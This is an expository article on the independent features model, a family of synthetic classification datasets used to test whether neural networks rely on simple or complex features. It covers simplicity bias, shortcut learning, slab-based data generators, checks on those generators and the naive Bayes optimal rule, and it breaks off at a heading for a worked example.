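# The independent features model: testing which features a classifier learns

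## What the independent features model is and what question it answers

The independent features model (IFM) is a family of probability distributions for artificial classification data. Each example has a label and a list of numbers, called coordinates, which are statistically independent of one another among examples with the same label. Researchers build such datasets to find out which parts of the input a trained classifier relies on. The classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn to sort inputs into classes by training on labelled examples.

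High accuracy does not show which features a classifier relies on. Swans and bears, for instance, differ in colour, shape and the backgrounds of their photographs. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a classifier using colour alone would be right about most of these photographs but wrong about white polar bears, while one using shape could be almost perfect. The two would score nearly the same on a test set with few polar bears.

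*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the problem. A small network was trained on images of stars and moons in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell the two classes apart by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new images with the same layout, but when location no longer predicted class, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned location. Testing it on more images with the original layout could not have shown this, because any of the three rules would classify those images correctly.

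The experimenters could list the candidate rules because they had drawn the pictures, but nobody has such a list for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Few people would have put the token on a list of features in advance. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) identifies the vagueness of the word "feature", which has no rigorous definition, as a key obstacle here. The IFM removes this vagueness by defining a feature as a coordinate, and the experimenter sets by hand how each coordinate depends on the label.

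### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

Shortcut learning is reliance on a feature that predicts the label in training but might not do so later. Location in the star and moon images is such a feature, and so is the hospital token. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a formal definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and after deployment it carries none. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. Under this definition, location in the star and moon images is not spurious, because shape alone determines every label and location adds no information. Much of the work on the IFM concerns coordinates that each determine the label completely, so the looser definition in the first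 sentence suits it better.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple features and ignore equally predictive complex ones. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, yet they usually do well on new data, and several researchers explained this by proposing that the training procedure favours simple functions. Shah and colleagues asked what this preference would do when a dataset offers both simple and complex features. They defined a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy attainable with that feature. For a single coordinate, this means counting thresholds. A linear coordinate needs one, and a nonlinear coordinate needs two or more for full separation.

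Simplicity bias concerns which feature a network learns in training, whereas shortcut learning concerns whether that feature still predicts the label afterwards. Either can occur without the other. A network that uses the simplest feature has taken no shortcut if that feature remains predictive. An unreliable feature can also be complex. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that, in some regimes, limiting the amount of training data keeps a network from learning unreliable complex cues.

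Simplicity bias is usually said to cause shortcut learning if simple features tend to be the unreliable ones, and Chou and Hoang (2026) describe the relation this way in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. Morwani and colleagues go further and treat the two terms as synonyms, which hides the condition that simple features tend to be unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues list the optimiser's bias towards simple functions as only one influence on what a network learns, alongside its architecture, the training data and the loss function. Their own example shows why architecture matters, since a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut because it applies the same filters at every position in an image.

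Researchers still disagree about how general the bias is. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) reports an experiment on data with one linear and one nonlinear component. The network used the linear component when its direction in the input space suited the architecture and shifted to the nonlinear one when it did not. Chou and Hoang trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict the parity of the sum of five integers, with the parity of the largest integer as a shortcut. When the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, 77% of runs of a two-layer model still learned the true rule well enough to classify every test example on which the shortcut was wrong. No runs did so at 50% agreement, where the shortcut did not help predict the label. A one-layer model showed the reverse pattern, with 33% of runs succeeding at 50% agreement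 and none at 90%.

Results like these are a reason to distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a given model extracts the feature from the input, so it can differ between models. Both are hard to measure in photographs, but in an IFM dataset the experimenter knows the predictivity of every coordinate exactly, because it follows from the distributions that generate the data.

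### The definition

Write x for the input, with coordinates x₁ to x_d, and y for the label, which is +1 or −1. A data distribution belongs to the IFM if it has the form

p(x, y) = r(y) · q₁(x₁|y) · q₂(x₂|y) · … · q_d(x_d|y).

The formula describes how to generate an example. We first draw a label from r, which gives the share of each class. Given that label, we then draw each coordinate x_i independently from its distribution q_i for that label. "Model" here means this procedure for generating data, not the network later trained on it. The definition allows x_i to be noise, which happens when q_i is the same for both labels.

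"Independent" here means that the coordinates are independent given the label. They are usually not independent over the whole dataset. Suppose the two labels are equally common and there are two coordinates, each of which equals the label with probability 0.9 and its opposite with probability 0.1. The four combinations of coordinate values then have the following probabilities.

| x₁, x₂ | Given y = +1 | Given y = −1 | Whole dataset | If x₁ and x₂ were independent overall |
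|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| +1, −1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| −1, +1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| −1, −1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Among the positive examples, x₁ and x₂ are independent: x₂ is +1 nine times in ten whatever x₁ is. For someone who cannot see the label, x₁ = +1 raises the probability that x₂ = +1 from 0.5 to 0.82, and the correlation between the two coordinates is 0.64. They are correlated only because both depend on the label. In general, the covariance of two coordinates in the IFM is r(+1) · r(−1) times the product of their gaps in class means. Two coordinates can therefore be dependent even when their covariance is zero. For example, a coordinate that is 0 for negative examples and −1 or +1 with equal chance for positive ones has mean 0 in both classes, so it is uncorrelated with every other coordinate even though it determines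 the label.

Because features in the IFM are independent given the label, an experimenter can alter one feature at a time. If two examples with the same label swap their values of x₂, the resulting pair is exactly as probable as the original. Swapping colours between photographs of bears would put polar bears in forests, because colour and background go together within the class. An experimenter can also overwrite a coordinate with values unrelated to the label, which removes only that coordinate's evidence. If the classifier's accuracy does not change, it was not using that coordinate for its decisions. Independence also means that the best possible classifier is known. It is the naive Bayes rule, which adds up the evidence from each coordinate.

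Not every synthetic dataset allows this. Chou and Hoang's parity task does not fit the IFM because, once the parity of the sum is given, any four of the integers determine the parity of the fifth. The shortcut and the true rule also depend on the same numbers.

When several coordinates each predict the label, the IFM tests which of them a network trained on the data uses and how far the network departs from the rule that uses them all.

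### Networks and training in brief

A two-class network takes an input x and returns a single number f(x), the logit. It predicts class +1 if the logit is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−f)) converts the logit into a probability for class +1, so a logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 2 gives about 88%. Equivalently, the logit is the logarithm of the odds of class +1.

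Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = a₁ · ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m · ReLU(w_m·x + b_m).

Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the input coordinates, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises on the other, and with enough units a network can approximate very complicated functions.

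Simple cases need few ReLU units. If x₁ is positive for one class and negative for the other, two units are enough, because ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) equals x₁. If x₂ is 0 in one class and ±1 in the other, three are enough, because ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(0.5) equals |x₂| − 0.5, which has the right sign in both classes. Even a tiny network could use either coordinate or both, so which it uses must depend on training.

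The loss measures a classifier's error during training. For a label y of ±1 and a logit f(x), the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). When the logit has size 2, the loss is about 0.13 if its sign is correct and 2.13 if it is wrong. Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step, it computes how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the loss over a small random batch of examples at each step.

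A single example pushes the logit with strength 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), which is 0.5 when the logit is zero and below 0.01 once the logit has the correct sign and magnitude 5. An example that the network already classifies confidently therefore barely changes the weights, even if the network has used only one of the features that could have classified it. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly describe cross-entropy as a loss that encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

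### Where the model comes from

The factorisation is much older than the question about neural networks. It is the assumption behind naive Bayes classifiers, for which Morwani and colleagues cite *Naive (Bayes) at Forty* (Lewis, 1998), a paper on the independence assumption in information retrieval, the field concerned with finding and sorting documents. In that setting, the coordinates record the words of a document and the label is its topic. The assumption is the "naive" part of the name, since words do not occur independently within a topic ("San" and "Francisco", for example), but people adopted it because it made the calculation easy. In work on feature reliance, researchers instead generate data that satisfy the assumption and ask what a network that does not assume independence will learn from them.

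Shah and colleagues took this step in 2020, without using the name. They objected that earlier theory studied data a straight line can separate, where training leads to the boundary with the widest margin. Such a boundary should resist small changes to the input, but real networks often do not. They therefore built datasets from one-dimensional blocks, one for each coordinate. Some blocks needed a single threshold and others needed several (the "slabs" of the next section), and they varied how simple and how predictive each block was. They also built an image version by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Their proof covered one small case, in which one coordinate was linear, one had three slabs, and the rest were pure noise.

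In their 2023 paper, Morwani and colleagues studied the general class under the name "independent features model" (IFM). They note that the model has a long history and claim neither the class nor the name as their own. They describe the synthetic datasets of Shah and colleagues as very specialised members of the class. Their main theorem, about infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, concerns IFM data that meet further conditions. One coordinate must separate the classes with a single threshold, no other coordinate may do so, and at least one of the others must still separate them completely with a more complicated boundary. A network could therefore classify such data using either a simple feature or an equally predictive complex one. The IFM itself does not require these conditions, so it also covers data where the simple coordinate is noisy, where all coordinates are equally simple,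 or where no coordinate is decisive on its own.

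## Building a dataset coordinate by coordinate

A program that generates IFM data follows the order of the formula, drawing first the label, usually +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then the coordinates. It can then apply a rotation that mixes the coordinates so that no column holds a single feature. Finally, it randomly splits the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the step size, and a test set.

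```
choose q_i( . | +1) and q_i( . | -1) for i = 1, ..., d
choose one rotation matrix R (or R = identity)
repeat n times:
    draw y from r
    for i = 1, ..., d:
        draw z[i] from q_i( . | y), with new random numbers for each i
    x = R z
    store x, y and z
split the n examples at random into training, validation and test sets
```

The network trains only on x and y. The experimenter keeps z, the coordinates before rotation, to locate each feature in later tests that alter one feature at a time.

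### The blocks

The distributions q_i determine what a dataset can test. Shah and colleagues use three kinds, which they call blocks. In the linear block, positive examples are uniform on [0.1, 1] and negative examples are uniform on [−1, −0.1]. In the noisy linear block, a share 1 − p of the points follows the linear block, and the remaining share p is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] regardless of label. A threshold at zero correctly classifies all of the first group and half of the second, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% with the default p = 0.1.

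In a k-slab block, the two classes occupy k alternating intervals, or slabs. All slabs in a block have the same width, neighbouring slabs are 0.2 apart, and the outermost ones end at −1 and +1. The classes in the linear block are also 0.2 apart. The table lists the positions when the central slab belongs to the negative class, and the accuracy of the best single threshold.

| Block | Negatives: distance from zero | Positives: distance from zero | Best single threshold |
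|---|---|---|---|
| 3-slab | 0 to 0.27 | 0.47 to 1 | 75% |
| 5-slab | 0 to 0.12 (three quarters of them), 0.76 to 1 (one quarter) | 0.32 to 0.56 | 68.75% |
| 7-slab | 0 to 0.06 (half), 0.57 to 0.69 (half) | 0.26 to 0.37 (seven eighths), 0.89 to 1 (one eighth) | 62.5% |

Each class is split evenly between the two sides of zero. The unequal shares in the 5-slab and 7-slab give both classes the same variance, so the average of x² is the same for both. This is impossible for the 3-slab, whatever the shares, because every positive example lies farther from zero than every negative one.

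Five points from a dataset with one linear, one noisy linear and one 5-slab coordinate might look like this:

| Label y | Linear | Noisy linear | 5-slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.51 |
| −1 | −0.88 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| −1 | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| −1 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

The noisy linear value in the third row, −0.06, lies in the uninformative interval and happens to have the wrong sign, but the other two coordinates in that row still determine the label. In the 5-slab column, −0.51 has a positive label while −0.03 and −0.91 have negative labels, so no single threshold can separate the two classes.

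A 45-degree rotation in the plane of the linear and 5-slab coordinates turns the first point's (0.42, −0.51) into about (0.66, −0.06). The rotation preserves distances between points, but each of the two columns now mixes both features.

### The datasets

Shah and colleagues combine these blocks into several datasets, whose names abbreviate their contents. L stands for linear, MS for multiple slabs, and LSN for linear, slab and noise.

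| Dataset | First coordinate | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-k | linear | k-slabs, with k = 5 or 7 |
| Noisy LMS-k | noisy linear, p = 0.1 | k-slabs |
| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab | 7-slabs |
| MS-5 | 5-slab | 5-slabs |
| LSN | linear, equal to y | one 3-slab, then d − 2 coordinates of Gaussian noise |

By default, the data have d = 50 coordinates, so LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 slab coordinates. The data are also randomly rotated by default. LSN is a simplified version for proofs, which leave d general. Its slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and −1 or +1 with equal probability for positive ones.

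In LMS-k, every coordinate fully determines the label, and the coordinates differ only in simplicity. In the noisy version, the simple coordinate is also the least reliable, so a network that relies only on it loses accuracy on ordinary test data. MS-5 can serve as a control because its coordinates are all equally simple.

A network that relies on the first coordinate in LMS-k may do so because the coordinate is simple or merely because a straight line fits it. In MS-(5,7), no coordinate has a linear relation to the label, so reliance on the 5-slab must have some other cause. This difference is a reason to use both datasets, although one of the NeurIPS reviewers of Shah and colleagues' paper thought that the synthetic datasets all shared roughly the same interesting property and that one would have been enough.

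### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues rank the blocks by simplicity, which they measure as the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary. The linear block needs one piece. A k-slab needs k − 1, one for each gap between neighbouring slabs, so the 3-slab needs two, the 5-slab four and the 7-slab six. The noisy linear block also needs only one. Noise lowers the coordinate's accuracy, but extra pieces would not help because the positions of the noisy points are unrelated to their labels.

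By this count, the noisy linear block is still a linear coordinate, even though no threshold completely separates its classes. A pure noise coordinate is neither linear nor nonlinear.

Morwani and colleagues distinguish linear from nonlinear coordinates by the values each class can take. On their linear coordinate, positive examples have values of at least some γ > 0 and negative examples have values of at most −γ. On every other coordinate, negative examples can take the value 0 and positive examples can take both −1 and +1, so no single threshold can separate the classes.

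Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that Shah and colleagues had not justified their count as a natural notion of simplicity, and had given no way to measure it except on data they had constructed. The second objection is not a problem within the IFM, where the count is known by construction, but it matters for any claim about photographs.

The first complaint partly applies here too, because the count doesn't depend on how many examples lie in each slab. Suppose only one negative example in a thousand fell in the outer slabs of a 5-slab. The block would still count as four pieces, although a rule with two thresholds would be right 99.95% of the time. A simpler rule can therefore be much more accurate on one block than on another with the same count, so experimenters should also report the simpler rule's accuracy.

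### What a linear learner finds in a slab

A linear learner predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. If it starts from zero weights and trains on cross-entropy, its first step moves the weight of x_i in proportion to the average of y·x_i over the data. This average is 0.55 for the linear block. It is zero for a 3-slab with positives at −1 and +1 and negatives at 0, because the two groups of positives cancel and the negatives contribute nothing.

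A threshold can help even when the average is zero. If we predict +1 whenever x exceeds 0.5, we classify all the negatives and half of the positives correctly, which is 75% of a balanced dataset.

But training will not lead a linear learner to this rule. On this coordinate, the average cross-entropy is the same for the weight w as for −w, since the data look the same after a reflection. The loss is also convex, so its value halfway between two weights is never higher than the average of its values at those weights. Zero is halfway between w and −w, so the loss is lowest at a weight of zero, where the learner gives every example a probability of 50%. A linear learner can therefore end at chance on data where the best linear rule scores 75%, because minimising cross-entropy is not the same as maximising accuracy.

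The cancellation depends on symmetry, so a small error in the generator can break it. If 70% of the positives lie at +1 and 30% at −1, their mean is 0.4 and the average of y·x becomes 0.2. The best single threshold now reaches 85% accuracy. A network could then use this coordinate with a linear rule, and an experimenter who counts it as nonlinear would misread the result.

Small samples cause a milder version of the same leak. Even with a fair generator, the average of y·x on the symmetric 3-slab varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.5/n), which is 0.07 for 100 examples and 0.003 for 50,000. A learner with 49 slabs and only 100 examples therefore has many accidental linear signals to fit. Adding a mirror image of every example, with the signs of its slab coordinates reversed, can remove these signals by making the averages exactly zero.

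### Predictivity and availability

While the blocks vary the shape of the boundary, a second kind of design keeps the boundary simple and varies predictivity and availability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the notion of availability and built a generator that sets it separately from predictivity.

Their generator starts with two hidden features, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c. Given the label, each has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and mean y·μ, so the best threshold for either is zero. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the feature equals the label:

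ρ_i = Pr(y = sign(z_i)), which the choice μ_i = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ_i − 1) achieves,

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for Gaussian probabilities. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 needs 1.04. The sign rule suits these features only because their best boundary is at zero. Applied to a symmetric slab it would give 50%, so for slabs predictivity has to mean the accuracy of the best rule that uses that coordinate alone, which is 100%.

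Availability is whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than its statistical value would warrant. Hermann and colleagues vary it through amplification and nesting. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant α_i before placing it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Nesting first passes the feature through random network layers, so a model must undo more transformations to recover it. Neither operation changes the label or the hidden feature, so predictivity stays at the level the experimenter set.

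Amplification can also represent repetition of a feature. If we copy a coordinate into r columns, together they form one direction in which the feature is √r times as large. The copies are not independent given the label, so the dataset no longer satisfies the IFM, but a suitable rotation turns it back into an IFM dataset with one amplified coordinate and r − 1 coordinates that are always zero. An object that covers more pixels of an image has a similar advantage, which Hermann and colleagues used to extend amplification to images.

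Hermann and colleagues' main experiments do not quite satisfy the IFM, because they give the two hidden features a covariance of 0.6 within each class, which changes the optimal rule. When both features are Gaussian with variance 1 and covariance σ, the best rule weights the shortcut by μ_s − σμ_c and the core feature by μ_c − σμ_s. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, the shortcut's best weight is 81% of the core feature's if σ = 0, but only about 40% if σ = 0.6. At that covariance, the shortcut's best weight becomes negative if its predictivity falls below about 0.78. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by comparing each network with the optimal rule for the same data, and they repeated their main experiment with covariances of 0.4 and 0.8. Setting the covariance to zero gives the simple naive Bayes answer.

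Marty and colleagues separate a feature's reliability from its difficulty using images of handwritten digits. Each image has the shape of the digit, a colour and a small watermark in the last column of pixels, each with its own noise setting. The watermark comes from a bank of K random patterns. A network must memorise the patterns to use them, so raising K makes the watermark harder to learn without making it less reliable.

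### Scale

Multiplying a coordinate by a constant changes how fast a network learns from it but not its predictivity. In a linear model that starts from zero, if a coordinate is ten times as large, the first step changes its weight by ten times as much. The weight then multiplies a value that is also ten times as large, so the coordinate's effect on the output is a hundred times as large.

A toy dataset with two coordinates shows how scale trades off against predictivity. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the reliable coordinate is β_c·y and the shortcut is β_s·a, where a equals the label with probability α. The condition for simplicity bias is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Each side is the average of y times one of the coordinates, so the condition compares how strongly the data pull on the two weights at the start of training. If the shortcut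 is right 90% of the time, β_s must be more than 1.25 times β_c to meet the condition, and if it is right 60% of the time, more than five times β_c. The paper notes that the condition conflates feature strength with data imbalance, so an experimenter who wants to know which of the two matters must vary them separately.

The effect of scale on a linear model may be temporary. With a squared-error loss and no penalty on large weights, rescaling a coordinate does not change which function fits best, because the weight can adjust to compensate. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models, unlike nonlinear ones, were relatively unbiased after training.

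Shah and colleagues' blocks all span the range from −1 to +1, but their standard deviations differ, at about 0.61 for the linear block and 0.45 for the 5-slab. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would equalise the spread but make the gaps unequal, at 0.33 on the linear coordinate and 0.45 on the slab. No rescaling can match both spread and gap. The comparison in MS-(5,7) is cleaner than the one in LMS-5 because the 5-slab and 7-slab have the same gap and almost exactly the same variance.

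Scale also determines whether a theorem covers a dataset. The main theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires γ ≥ 1, so the linear coordinate must keep both classes at least as far from zero as the positive class's values of −1 and +1 on the other coordinates. LMS-5 fails this requirement because its linear coordinate comes within 0.1 of zero, while the positives on the 5-slabs come no closer than 0.32. Multiplying all coordinates by the same number does not change the ratio of these distances. Enlarging only the linear coordinate would satisfy the requirement, but would also make that coordinate more available.

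### Noise and the number of complex coordinates

The type of noise in a coordinate affects how much a classifier gains from using a second one. In the noisy linear block, all the unreliable values lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so a value of 0.5 always means the example is positive. A binary coordinate that matches the label 90% of the time can be wrong at either value. With p = 0.1, two noisy linear coordinates are both uninformative in only 1% of examples, so a classifier that uses both and guesses on those examples is 99.5% accurate. Two binary coordinates that are each right 90% of the time give no more than 90% accuracy together, because when they disagree the classifier can't tell which one is right.

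With more slabs, a network that uses only the linear coordinate ignores more evidence about the class. More slabs also increase the margin by which a classifier could separate the classes. Shah and colleagues note that averaging one suitable rule per coordinate gives a margin that grows like √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so a small change to the input would no longer flip the prediction. They tested up to 249 slabs alongside one linear coordinate, and the networks still used only the linear one.

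Adding more slabs also makes them easier to use, an effect not measured by the number of linear pieces. Suppose we apply one threshold, 0.22, to each of the 49 slabs of LMS-5. On average, a positive example exceeds the threshold on half of its slabs and a negative example on one eighth. If we predict +1 when at least 14 of the 49 values exceed the threshold, we are right more than 99% of the time. A slab needs four thresholds to determine the label alone, but the 49 slabs together need only one each. A network that ignores all 49 is therefore ignoring a way to predict the label that is less complex than a 5-slab.

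If noise coordinates outnumber the training examples, a linear rule can usually fit every training label from the noise alone. The network may then reach perfect training accuracy without using any of the features under study, and its test accuracy will show that it has memorised the data.

### Sample size

The training set must be large enough for a network to learn the complex coordinates. Shah and colleagues use 50,000 examples for LMS-5 and 40,000 for the noisy LMS-7, while Hermann and colleagues use 3,200 for their two features. The number of slabs, k, must also be small. Shah and colleagues point out that gradient-based training fails on such alternating patterns when k is large, and they chose k = 5 and k = 7 because SGD learns those patterns quickly.

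Sample size may also affect which feature a network prefers. Marty and colleagues model a learner as something that compresses the labels. It pays a fixed cost in bits for describing a rule, plus a cost for each example that the rule predicts imperfectly. A complex rule is worth its extra description once

n × (bits saved per example) > (extra bits needed to describe the rule).

The noisy linear coordinate with p = 0.1 leaves one bit of uncertainty in a tenth of the examples, so a slab that determines every label saves 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. If the theory is right, a network trained on that many examples should switch to the slabs unless describing them takes more than 4,000 extra bits. In LMS-k without noise, the linear coordinate already determines every label, so the saving is zero and no amount of data should cause a switch. The noisy version is therefore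 worth running at several sample sizes, because a preference found at one size may not hold at another.

### Rotation

Rotating the data prevents a network from benefiting from treating columns separately, but it often makes no difference to a fully connected network, whose hidden units each see all the inputs. If we rotate both the data and the initial weights of every hidden unit, the weighted sums match those in the unrotated network at the start and after every step of ordinary gradient descent. Gaussian initial weights are as likely after a rotation as before it, so training on rotated data gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the original. Morwani and colleagues also note that their results hold for any rotation of the dataset. The argument fails for optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately.

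It also fails for convolutional networks. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* describes data in which the two classes form concentric circles in one plane of a high-dimensional space, with noise in all other directions. A sufficiently wide fully connected network can learn the circular boundary wherever the plane lies. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network for images, seldom learned it when the plane was chosen at random. These data are not an IFM, because a point's position along one axis of the circle limits its position along the other. But they show that a random rotation can make a feature unlearnable for such a network, in which case the network's failure to use that feature would not be evidence about simplicity.

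If a network needs rotated data, a true rotation is better than independent random directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap slightly, with a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, so changing the input along one also changes it a little along the other. The columns of a rotation matrix R are exactly perpendicular, and multiplying x by the transpose of R recovers the original coordinates.

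### Checks before training

The simplest check is to plot each original coordinate separately for the two classes. This catches errors such as the 70/30 split and swapped probabilities in the noisy linear block. With p = 0.1, swapping p and 1 − p would make 90% of the points uninformative and reduce the best accuracy from 95% to 55%.

Plots of single coordinates cannot show whether the coordinates are independent given the label. To test this, we can shuffle one coordinate's values among the positive examples and, separately, among the negative ones. Under the IFM, the shuffled dataset has the same distribution as the original. Shuffling across both classes together would also destroy the coordinate's link with the label, which is useful for measuring how much a classifier relies on the coordinate but does not test independence given the label. A quick way to compare the original and shuffled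 datasets is to compute the correlations between coordinates within each class. With 25,000 examples per class and 50 coordinates, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.02, so a value of 0.1 points to an error.

Correlations miss some dependence, however. Suppose the programmer draws one random distance from zero per example and uses it for all 49 slabs, with a new random sign for each. The signs make every correlation zero, but the slabs all repeat the same information. Training a classifier to tell original rows from shuffled rows of the same class is a more sensitive test. If it scores reliably above 50% on new rows, the coordinates are dependent. Dependence matters most when the coordinates are noisy. If several noisy linear coordinates are uninformative in the same examples, combining them gives no more than the 95% accuracy of a single one, so a network that uses only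 one loses no accuracy by ignoring the others.

The experimenter must also show that the network can learn each feature alone. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate and trained networks on the slabs with the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy. Without this result, a preference for the linear coordinate might only mean that the slabs were too hard to learn. Replacing the removed coordinate with values unrelated to the label is better than deleting it, because the input keeps its dimension and scale. The training settings should also match. On the noisy LMS-7 data, Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings, including one that had worked for learning the 7-slabs alone, so an unsuitable step size is unlikely to explain their result.

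The last test uses MS-5, a dataset in which all coordinates have the same distribution. Networks that start from different random weights should therefore learn to rely on different coordinates. If they all rely most on the same one, the likely cause is an error in the generator or in the code that measures reliance.

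## Working out what naive Bayes would do

To judge whether a network neglects a coordinate, we need to know how much the best possible classifier would use it. For IFM data, we can calculate this from the distributions without training anything.

### Adding up the evidence

For an input x, Bayes' theorem gives the odds of the two labels as

P(+1|x) / P(−1|x) = [r(+1) / r(−1)] × [p(x|+1) / p(x|−1)].

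The last ratio compares how probable the whole input is in each class. With many coordinates it is usually hard to estimate, because any dataset contains only a tiny share of the possible combinations of values. In the IFM, however, both probabilities are products over the coordinates. The ratio is therefore also a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

f*(x) = log[r(+1)/r(−1)] + ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_d(x_d), where ℓ_i(x_i) = log[q_i(x_i|+1) / q_i(x_i|−1)].

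The naive Bayes rule predicts +1 if f*(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The first term of f*(x) is the log prior odds, which is zero when the classes are equally common. Each ℓ_i is the log-likelihood ratio of one coordinate. A value nine times as likely among positive examples as among negative ones contributes ln 9 = 2.20, and a pure noise coordinate always contributes zero.

Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, describe this rule as a special case of logistic regression, which models the log odds as a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant. Here the inputs are the log-likelihood ratios, and every weight is one. A classifier that ignores a coordinate gives that coordinate's log-likelihood ratio a weight of zero.

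No classifier can be more accurate than this rule on IFM data. A classifier's prediction for x is right with the probability of the predicted label given x, so the best it can do is always pick the more probable label. The sign of f*(x) identifies that label because f*(x) is the log odds. On real data, naive Bayes can be less accurate than the best possible classifier because the coordinates are dependent or because it uses q_i estimated from a sample. Neither problem arises on IFM data when the experimenter uses the generator's true distributions.

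This function is also the target of cross-entropy training. If the probability of label +1 at x is η, the expected loss of a logit f is η·log(1 + exp(−f)) + (1 − η)·log(1 + exp(f)). This is smallest at f = log[η/(1 − η)], which is f*(x). A large enough network that minimised the expected loss would therefore match naive Bayes in its confidence as well as its predictions. If a trained network differs from f*, the cause must be limited data, the architecture or the training procedure.

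### The shape of each coordinate's evidence

The log-likelihood ratio of a coordinate can be a straight line, a curve or a series of steps. The table gives some examples, all with logarithms to base e.

| Coordinate | Distribution given the label | Log-likelihood ratio | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal variances | mean μ·y, variance σ² | 2μx/σ² | straight line |
| Binary, −1 or +1 | equals y with probability p | x · ln[p/(1 − p)] | straight line |
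| Gaussian, unequal variances | mean 0, standard deviation σ₊ or σ₋ | ln(σ₋/σ₊) + (x²/2)(1/σ₋² − 1/σ₊²) | parabola |
| Gaussian 3-slab | positives around −1 and +1, negatives around 0, standard deviation s | ln cosh(x/s²) − 1/(2s²) | V with a rounded tip |
| Noisy linear block | uniform pieces | −∞ below −0.1, 0 in the middle, +∞ above 0.1 | steps |

For Gaussians with equal variances, the logarithm of each density contains the same x² term, so these terms cancel in the log ratio and leave a linear function of x. If the variances differ, the x² terms don't cancel, and two classes with the same mean can still be distinguished using two thresholds rather than one.

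If all coordinates are binary, the boundary of the naive Bayes rule is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in higher dimensions. Peot proves this in *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (1996), using the fact that a binary coordinate has only two values and a straight line can pass through any two points. He credits the result to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) and extends it to coordinates with several values by giving each value its own yes-or-no input. For example, a colour that can be red, blue or yellow becomes three inputs, and the rule is linear in those.

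Whether a coordinate counts as linear depends on how we encode it. A 3-slab whose only values are −1, 0 and +1 needs two thresholds, but if we replace it with three yes-or-no inputs, one for each value, a linear learner can classify it perfectly.

For the Gaussian 3-slab, half of the positive examples come from a Gaussian centred at −1 and half from one centred at +1. Dividing the average of these two densities by the negative density gives

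½ · [exp((2x − 1)/(2s²)) + exp((−2x − 1)/(2s²))] = exp(−1/(2s²)) · cosh(x/s²),

where cosh(u) is the average of exp(u) and exp(−u). The logarithm is the formula in the table.

With s = 0.25, the log-likelihood ratio is −8 at x = 0 and 7.3 at x = ±1. It crosses zero at about ±0.54 rather than at ±0.5, the midpoints between the centres, because only half of the positives are centred at 1 and half at −1. This makes the odds at the midpoints two to one in favour of the negative class. Naive Bayes is right about 96.8% of the time using this coordinate alone. Except near x = 0, the log-likelihood ratio is almost exactly 16·|x| − 8.7, which three ReLU units can compute.

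### A worked example

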